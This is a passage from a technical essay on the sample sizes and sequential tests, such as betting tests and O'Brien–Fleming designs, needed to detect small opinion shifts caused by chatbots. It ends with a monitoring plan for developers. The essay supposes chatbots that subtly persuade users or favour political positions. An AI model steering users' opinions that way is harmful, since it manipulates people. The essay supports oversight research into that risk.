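z² = (1 + 1/g)(2 log(1/α) + log(1 + g))

The test is two-sided because the distribution covers positive and negative effects equally. With s = 14.8, τ = 0.7 and 1,364 pairs, g is about 3 and the estimate must be at least 3.1 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 in a fixed-sample test.

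For 80 percent power at the planned end, the true effect must be z + 0.84 standard errors from zero. The boundary itself depends on n, so a planner has to find the sample by trial and error. For a 1-point effect and σ = 10.5, where a two-sided fixed-sample test needs 3,460 people:

| Spread of the bets, τ | People | Relative to the fixed-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 points | 10,200 | 2.9 |
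| 0.7 points | 6,630 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 points | 7,620 | 2.2 |

A mixture width τ of about 0.7 times the effect is close to the best choice. Making τ four times too wide delays detection much less than making it four times too narrow. With a wide mixture, the bettor wastes money on effects that are too large, but the penalty, log(1 + g), grows slowly. If the mixture is too narrow, nearly all the money goes on effects so small that the bettor hardly stakes anything.

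These sample sizes are based only on studies that are beyond the boundary at the end. Many others will have crossed it earlier and fallen back, and counting them lowers the factor from 1.9 to about 1.6. On the same basis, a two-sided bettor who knows the effect's size but not its direction needs 1.33 times the fixed sample.

Researchers have to fix τ before they see the data, but they don't need to choose it precisely. If they think the effect could be anywhere from 1 to 10 points, they might use τ = 2. Detecting a 1-point effect then takes about 7,260 people. Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 95, which is nearly three times as many as a fixed-sample test needs but still very few. The betting test that did badly in Holmes and Walker's comparison used a mixture about 11 times too wide.

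The universal portfolio is also a mixture, but nobody chooses its spread. With s = 14.8, stakes between −1 and 1 are log-optimal for effects between −1.1 and 1.1 points. The portfolio spreads its money over these effects with a standard deviation of 0.78 points, which happens to be nearly ideal for detecting a 1-point effect. With the Canadian noise (σ = 18), the standard deviation would be 2.3 points, which is wider than ideal but not badly so.

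The normal mixture's false-alarm guarantee is exact only if the differences are normally distributed and s is known. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas mention a version valid for any data with known limits, but it has to assume the largest possible spread. For differences between −200 and 200 points, s would be 200 instead of 14.8, which would require about 180 times as many people. In practice, researchers would estimate s and rely on a large sample.

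### The limit on stakes

Stakes can't exceed 1 in these betting tests, and many strategies use a lower cap. Online Newton step caps them at ½, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a default cap of ½ or ¾.

A cap on λ slows the test even if the data contain no noise. Since log(1 + x) is never greater than x, log wealth can't grow by more than λμ per pair on average. For the 2.9-point difference between the pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots, μ is 0.0145. With λ capped at ½, growth is at most 0.00725 per pair, so reaching 3.00 takes at least 413 pairs on average. Durand and Wintenberger (2025) prove in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* that for some data with this average difference, no bettor with the same cap can ever reject sooner.

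With the actual noise, the capped bettor needs about 457 pairs on average. The one-sided fixed-sample test needs 162 for 80 percent power.

The cap delays detection most when most people barely move. In the earlier example, the chatbot moves one person in forty by 40 points and nobody else. If ratings are otherwise perfectly stable, a bettor who stakes the maximum of 1 gains 20 percent each time one of the movers appears in the treatment arm. The bettor needs 17 movers to multiply their money by more than 20, which takes about 680 pairs. The sample-size formula for the fixed test gives about 240 pairs.

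For the same reason, better measurement helps a betting test less than an ordinary one. Halving the noise cuts the fixed sample an ordinary test needs to a quarter, but a capped bettor needs at least 600/δ pairs on average, even with a cap of 1 and no noise.

Researchers can reduce this problem in several ways:

- **Raise the cap.** A stake of 0.95 is still safe from bankruptcy. In the 2.9-point example, it reduces the average from 457 pairs to 265.
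- **Pair similar people.** If two people start with the same rating and a coin flip decides who talks to the persuading chatbot, the difference between their changes equals the difference between their final ratings. It can't exceed 100 points, so the bettor can divide by 100 instead of 200 and stake twice as much per point. The minimum falls to 300/δ pairs. Regression adjustment has nearly the same benefit when the two people's predicted ratings are close.
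- **Limit each person's change.** Counting every change above 20 points as 20 allows stakes five times as large. But this alters the question, and in the example with one mover in forty it would halve the effect.
- **Use a large-sample method.** The normal mixture has no cap, because its wealth formula can't become negative. The test that Lindon and colleagues developed at Netflix also avoids the cap and includes regression adjustment.

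Large-sample methods are the most attractive for a study with thousands of participants, but their guarantee is approximate. The approximation is worst early in the study and when a few people's ratings change by very large amounts. Researchers who use these methods should collect at least a few hundred pairs before first checking the result, and should simulate the false-alarm rate with realistic ratings.

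### What simulations have found

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas compared how wealth grew under several strategies in 100 simulated data sets of 1,000 observations each. In two of their three scenarios, the hypothesis was wrong by about 0.09 and 0.46 standard deviations. For comparison, a 1-point effect with s = 14.8 is 0.07 standard deviations. The strategies performed similarly. This is the most relevant comparison for persuasion research, although it doesn't show how soon each test rejected the hypothesis.

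Waudby-Smith and colleagues found clear differences between strategies only when the best stake exceeded online Newton step's cap. In one simulation, the hypothesized share of successes was 30 percent and the true share was 40 percent. The best stake was below the cap, and online Newton step kept up with the other strategies. In another, the hypothesized share was 40 percent and the true share was 90 percent, and online Newton step fell behind permanently. Effects that large are rare in persuasion, but low noise can also push the best stake past the cap.

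Durand and Wintenberger compared online Newton step with two other low-regret strategies and describe the results as inconclusive. They ran 500 simulations per setting, with α = 5 percent and up to 1,000 observations. Online Newton step performed best when the effect kept changing direction, but most of these experiments tested several averages at once, so the effect could take many directions instead of only up or down, as with a single average.

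One experiment tested a single average, the difference in accuracy between two forecasters. A constant stake of ½ did about as well as online Newton step and a mixture method. Bettors who used the true probabilities rejected the null hypothesis soonest, but those who assumed probabilities halfway between the two forecasts had no power. Betting on a confident but wrong guess about the effect can therefore be much worse than using an all-purpose rule.

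The newest comparison, *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026), does identify a best strategy. It studied tests that look for any difference between two distributions, such as two sets of images. These tests must learn both what to bet on and how much to stake. After each observation, they update a payoff function, which turns the next observation into a gain or loss.

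GRAPA sets its stake using past gains and losses, but many of those came from early, poor payoff functions. The method by Xu and colleagues instead estimates how the current function would have done on past observations. It leaves out each observation in turn, learns the function from the others and calculates the payoff on the one it left out. It then uses the best stake for these payoffs as its next stake.

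Over 1,000 runs per problem, a version that also bets cautiously at first matched or beat every competitor in most cases. On some problems, its power was more than 5 percentage points higher than that of GRAPA and online Newton step. It also beat the universal portfolio.

This advantage disappears in a simple persuasion experiment, because the payoff from a pair is always D, whichever other pairs are left out. The leave-one-out payoffs therefore equal the historical ones, and the method chooses the same stake as GRAPA. The method might help a little if researchers keep refitting the regression line that adjusts for earlier opinions, because refitting changes the payoffs, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

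Their early caution could be more useful. In one problem, it raised power by almost 10 percentage points, though it also led to fewer very early rejections. Most of an experiment on small persuasive effects resembles this early stage, because the effect estimate stays imprecise. With a true effect of 1 point and s = 14.8, the standard error is as large as the effect after 220 pairs and still 0.4 points after 1,364, so a bettor who relies on the data alone never learns the right stake very precisely.

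### Choosing a stake for a small effect

For this reason, a good guess made beforehand is usually better than a clever learning rule. The table shows the maximum number of people for 80 percent power with each of two fixed stakes and with an equal split between them, assuming σ = 10.5 and a one-sided 5 percent test.

| True effect | Fixed-sample test planned for this effect | Stake for half a point (0.45) | Stake for 1 point (0.91) | Half the money on each |
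|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10,900 | 15,200 | 61,700 | At most 18,500 |
| 1 point | 2,730 | 4,680 | 3,790 | At most 4,620 |
| 3 points | 303 | 1,150 | 671 | At most 811 |

With the split, the total is always at least half of what the better stake alone would have earned, so it reaches 20 no later than that stake alone would have reached 40.

If researchers are confident that the effect is about 1 point, the fixed stake of 0.91 is hard to improve on. If the effect might be only half a point, splitting the money adds at most 22 percent to the sample for a 1-point effect and avoids needing a sample of 61,700 if the effect is that small. More stakes make sense when the plausible effects cover a wider range, but stakes for effects above 1.1 points would add little here because they would all exceed the cap.

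## What would it take to detect such effects in a chatbot in everyday use?

In the persuasion experiments, every treated person discusses the chosen topic once and then answers a question about it. Ordinary users may never mention the topic, or may return to it for months, and usually nobody asks for their opinion. Some of these differences increase the sample size needed, while others cause errors that a larger sample can't fix.

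### Most conversations are about something else

Suppose a chatbot moves opinion on a policy by 5 points when people discuss the policy with it, but only 2 percent of conversations do so. If researchers measure one conversation per person, the average effect is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points. With σ = 18, detecting it takes

N ≈ 31.4 × 18² / 0.1² ≈ 1,020,000 people

If the researchers can identify the relevant conversations in both arms, they are looking for a 5-point effect again and need only 407 of those conversations, which takes about 20,000 people. In general, if a share q of conversations is relevant, measuring everyone multiplies the required sample by 1/q², while measuring only the relevant conversations multiplies it by 1/q.

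*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) gives realistic values for q. Zu used language models to classify users' messages in 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9 percent of them.

| Conversations | Share with political content | People needed if everyone counts | People needed if only relevant conversations count |
|---|---|---|---|
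| Shared publicly by users | 18.7% | 11,600 | 2,200 |
| All three collections | 3.9% | 268,000 | 10,400 |
| The example above | 2% | 1,020,000 | 20,300 |

*For a 5-point effect in relevant conversations, σ = 18, a two-sided 5 percent test and 80 percent power.*

Even 2 percent is probably too high for a single policy. Zu's definition of politics includes help with official documents and complaints to public agencies, and users asked for information or help with a text far more often than they gave an opinion.

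Researchers must select conversations by something the chatbot could not have influenced. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a civil and a confrontational chatbot that open in the same way, but their conversations quickly diverge because people react differently. Selecting conversations by their full text would then leave different kinds of people in the two arms. Selecting by the user's first message is safer, although a returning user's first message may reflect earlier conversations with the same version. Randomizing people only after they send a relevant first message avoids this problem too.

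To persuade people with a chatbot, a campaign first has to get them to talk to it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. They then advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot.

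Those people were 0.9 percent of everyone who saw the advertisement. If they moved by the lasting 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw it would be 0.044 points. With a residual standard deviation of 24 percentage points, similar to that of Canadian vote choice, detecting this effect would take more than 9 million people.

The 5-point estimate may also be too high outside a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video advertisement's effect in their survey experiment would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. There is no comparable figure for chatbots here, and the researchers assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. If it also kept only 14 percent, or 0.7 points, the number of relevant conversations needed would rise from 407 to about 20,800. If 2 percent of people had such a conversation,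 finding that many would again take about a million people.

### One person, many conversations

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in four countries, or about 162 each. Suppose these people had rated the same policy after every conversation, with a correlation of 0.3 between one person's ratings after baseline adjustment (an invented value). The correction for repeated ratings is

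1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 161 × 0.3 ≈ 49

so the 202,590 ratings would provide as much information as about 4,100 ratings from different people. Asking these users even more often would barely help. With this correlation, no number of ratings from one person is worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3, independent ones.

If each user stays with one version of the chatbot but researchers treat all the ratings as independent, their standard error will be about one-seventh of what it should be. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent would then have an actual rate of about 78 percent.

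Betting tests have the same weakness. If a user in the treatment arm has become more favourable to a policy for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, their next rating will probably be high too. A bettor who notices this can make money even if the chatbot has no effect, so each person should supply only one bet.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that subtle persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than manipulation within one. To measure its combined effect, a developer would have to randomly assign each user to a version of the chatbot and keep them on it for months.

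In a long assignment, more people eventually discuss the topic. If each conversation has a 2 percent chance of being relevant, 64 percent of people have at least one relevant conversation among 50. If a third of a 5-point effect remained when researchers measured it, the average over everyone would be about 1.1 points instead of 0.1, and detecting it would take about 9,000 people instead of a million. This estimate is optimistic, because some people talk about politics all the time and others never do.

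### Missing answers and changing news

In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, only 3,412 of 5,198 paid participants answered the follow-up. Ordinary users have less reason to reply, and the chatbot may influence who does.

Suppose half the users support a policy and rate it 70, the other half rate it 30, and neither version of the chatbot changes anyone's mind. With the old version, 20 percent of both groups answer the survey. The new version slightly annoys opponents, so 19 percent of them answer. The average among respondents is then 50.5 instead of 50, a false effect five times as large as the 0.1 points in the dilution example. Surveying more users would only make the false effect look more certain.

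Adjusting for opinions recorded beforehand removes this error, since nobody's rating has changed. It doesn't help if people whose minds the chatbot changed are more or less willing to answer than others.

News can also change how users write. Zu compared conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. American users' political messages became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme, with no comparable change elsewhere. A developer that had released a new model that day and compared users before and after could easily have attributed the change to the model. The change may also partly reflect who chose to speak up, so it doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed.

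Randomly assigning people to two versions at the same time largely solves this problem, because both groups live through the same news.

### Testing for drift without a control group

In theory, a test could work without a control group, because rational people can't expect new evidence to change their beliefs in a predictable direction. If they expected tomorrow's evidence to raise their confidence in a claim from 60 to 65 percent, they should already be 65 percent confident.

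Someone about to watch two coin tosses, for example, gives two heads a 25 percent chance. After the first toss, that belief rises to 50 percent or falls to zero with equal probability, so on average it is still 25 percent. This is called the martingale property. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses it to test whether people update their beliefs rationally, without needing to know what information they received.

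A monitor could ask users how likely a factual claim is, before and after they use a chatbot, and test whether the average change is zero. With a single group, the required sample is 7.85s²/δ², where s here is the standard deviation of individual changes. If s is 18 points, detecting an average change of 1 point takes about 2,540 people, a quarter of the number needed with two arms. The questions have to be about probabilities, because changes in people's agreement with a policy need not average zero.

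However, rejecting the hypothesis that beliefs don't drift wouldn't show that the chatbot manipulates anyone, because beliefs can drift for several innocent reasons.

An honest chatbot can shift users' average belief when their starting belief, or prior, differs from the one a better-informed evaluator would have chosen. Suppose users give a set of claims an average 60 percent chance of being true, but only half are true. A chatbot that convinces everyone of the truth lowers the average belief by 10 points.

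Augenblick and Rabin simulated this case in a 2019 version of their paper. They gave rational believers a prior of 60 percent when the correct prior was 50 percent. A simple drift test flagged these believers in 11 percent of simulations with 10 series of beliefs, 20 percent with 30 series, and 52 percent with 100. The test was much worse at detecting believers who had the right prior but weighed the evidence badly, flagging them at most 10 percent of the time.

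**Distrust.** *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives the drift for a rational listener who suspects that a source may not be what it claims. When the source can give only two answers, the drift is

(1 − τ)(a − b)(q₁ − q₂)

where τ is the listener's trust, a is how often the real source gives a favourable answer, and b is how often the listener thinks a dishonest source would. The listener's belief is q₁ after a favourable answer and q₂ after an unfavourable one. With τ = 0.8, a = 0.5, b = 0.9 and beliefs of 60 and 30 percent, the drift is 0.2 × (−0.4) × 30 = −2.4 points. The average belief falls because favourable answers arrive less often than the suspicious listener expected.

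The martingale property holds on average across everything that might have happened, but a monitor has data only on what did happen. If a month's news typically shifts everyone's beliefs by 2 points in the same direction, the standard error can't fall below 2 points, no matter how many people answer.

Random errors in people's survey answers cause regression to the mean if a monitor separately analyzes people whose initial scores were high or low.

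Augenblick and Rabin prefer another test, which compares how much a person's belief moves with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of squared changes in the probability p that the person assigns, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a rational person with a correct prior, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. Among 3,408 people forecasting world events, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20 percent.

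This test is poorly suited to detecting persuasion. If a chatbot moved everyone from 50 to 75 percent, movement and the fall in uncertainty would both be 0.0625, so the test would miss the effect. Survey noise also inflates movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for beliefs near 50 percent, random errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points to explain the forecasters' result. They think this is implausibly high, but hurried answers in a chat window could be that noisy.

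### Comparing versions of a chatbot

Developers can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning users to an old or a new version. Netflix tests software this way, upgrading some devices and leaving others on the existing version, according to Lindon and colleagues. For a chatbot, this would test whether the two versions affect opinion differently. If both move people by 5 points in the same direction, the test should find no difference.

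In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations with six models from different companies shifted opinions compared with the travel group, but found no significant overall difference between the models. The study had only about 43 people per model and topic, so with σ = 18, a comparison of two models on one topic could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. The models may therefore differ more than the result suggests.

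If the old version moves people by 5 points and the new one by 5.5, a developer needs 40,700 relevant conversations to detect the difference. If 2 percent of conversations are relevant, that takes about 2 million people.

To measure the whole effect, a developer needs a group that the conversation hasn't influenced yet. One option is to randomize when to ask people for their opinion. After people send a first message about a policy, the developer asks half of them before the chatbot replies and the other half when the conversation ends. Everyone gets the normal chatbot, and the difference between the groups' answers is the effect of the conversation. But people may be more willing to answer while they wait for a reply, so the developer has to compare the response rates and adjust for earlier opinions.

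### One long test or several short ones

A monitor needs an open-ended test when nobody knows how long a version of the chatbot will stay in use or how large its effect might be. Lindon and colleagues point out that waiting for a fixed sample large enough to detect small effects can leave a large, harmful effect undetected for too long.

Waudby-Smith, Kennedy and Ramdas (2023), in *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference*, give a rule for large samples. Testing begins after m people. At the 5 percent level, their formula rejects the hypothesis of no effect after N people if

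z² ≥ 7.81 + log(N/m)

where z is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. The threshold is 2.80 standard errors at the start, 3.18 when the sample has grown tenfold and 3.52 when it has grown a hundredfold. Starting at m = 2,000 with σ = 18, a monitor needs at most about 21,000 people to detect a 1-point effect with 80 percent power. A fixed-sample test needs 10,200.

The open-ended test needs many more people if the effect changes after monitoring begins. Suppose a monitor has measured 100,000 people while the chatbot had no effect, and an update then introduces a 1-point effect. Because the old data dilute the new effect, the test needs up to 63,000 more people to detect it. A fixed-sample test that uses only people who arrive after the update still needs 10,200.

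For a chatbot that changes every few months, it is therefore usually better to run a separate fixed-horizon test on each version. Researchers also need to update the results regularly. In the 2025 experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements.

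If there is no effect, four tests a year at the 5 percent level produce at least one false alarm in 19 percent of years. Correcting for this with the Bonferroni method requires 42 percent more people in each test. If a test has to end early, the induced tests of Koning and van Meer allow a later study to build on its result.

If a chatbot moves supporters of a policy up by 2 points and an equal number of opponents down by 2, the average effect is zero, and no choice of horizon helps to detect the shifts. Detecting them takes a separate test of each group, with about 3,080 people per group at a significance level of 2.5 percent. The monitor has to define the groups by opinions recorded before the conversation.

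Hewitt and colleagues found a hint of such a pattern. After conversations about US policy, the standard deviation of opinions had risen by 0.11 on their 0–10 scale, or about 1 point out of 100, but the difference from the control group was not significant (P = 0.07).

### What developers and researchers have published

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, according to OpenAI figures that Zu cites. A million people would be only 0.14 percent of them, so a large developer has enough users for any of these tests.

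OpenAI publishes statistics on ChatGPT, called OpenAI Signals, to show who uses AI, where use is growing and what people use it for. The released data run to the third quarter of 2026. They can help estimate dilution but don't show whether anyone's opinion has changed.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation and voice modes and measured their emotional well-being. A similar study could ask about opinions.

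In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues, several of them at Google, were still calling for data and measurements that follow users over long periods. Hewitt and colleagues offer DeliberationBench as a monitoring tool, and Chen and colleagues recommend continuous benchmarking, but their own studies used recruited participants. None of this work continuously monitors how everyday use changes opinions, though a developer could do so without publishing the results.

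### A monitoring plan

The following plan tests whether one ordinary conversation with the current version of a chatbot changes opinions on policy. The developer pays a panel of users and asks them to rate the same 20 policies when they join. When a member first sends a message about one of these policies, the developer randomly chooses whether to ask for a new rating before the reply or after the conversation. Each person counts only once. Before the study begins, the developer sets every scale so that higher ratings mean more agreement with the position the model is suspected of favouring.

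| Part of the plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Effect sought | An average of 1 point in relevant conversations, in either direction |
| Residual standard deviation | 25 points |
| Significance level and power | 5 percent, two-sided, and 80 percent |
| Method | O'Brien–Fleming design with five equally spaced looks |
| Maximum sample | About 20,200 people |
| Expected sample if the effect is 1 point | About 16,000 people |
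| Expected sample if there is no effect | About 20,000 people |

The assumed noise is 25 points, higher than the usual 18, because the first rating may be weeks old. In the 2025 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, a month's delay raised the standard errors by a third to a half. A fixed-sample test would need 31.4 × 25², or about 19,600 people, and analyzing the data five times adds 3 percent to that number.

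The developer stops and reports an effect if the difference between the two groups reaches these limits:

| People so far | Difference needed, in standard errors | Difference needed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4,040 | 4.56 | 3.6 |
| 8,080 | 3.23 | 1.8 |
| 12,100 | 2.63 | 1.2 |
| 16,200 | 2.28 | 0.9 |
| 20,200 | 2.04 | 0.7 |

The panel has to be larger than the sample. If members have one conversation a week and 2 percent of conversations concern one of the 20 policies, about 41 percent of members will have a relevant conversation within six months. If two thirds of those members answer, about the same share as in the five-week follow-up by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, the panel needs about 75,000 members. It needs to be larger if a small group of users accounts for most political conversations.

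At the end, the developer also tests initial supporters and opponents separately, each at the 2.5 percent significance level. If each group has about 10,100 people, each test has 80 percent power to detect a shift of about 1.5 points, even if the two groups' shifts cancel out in the overall average.
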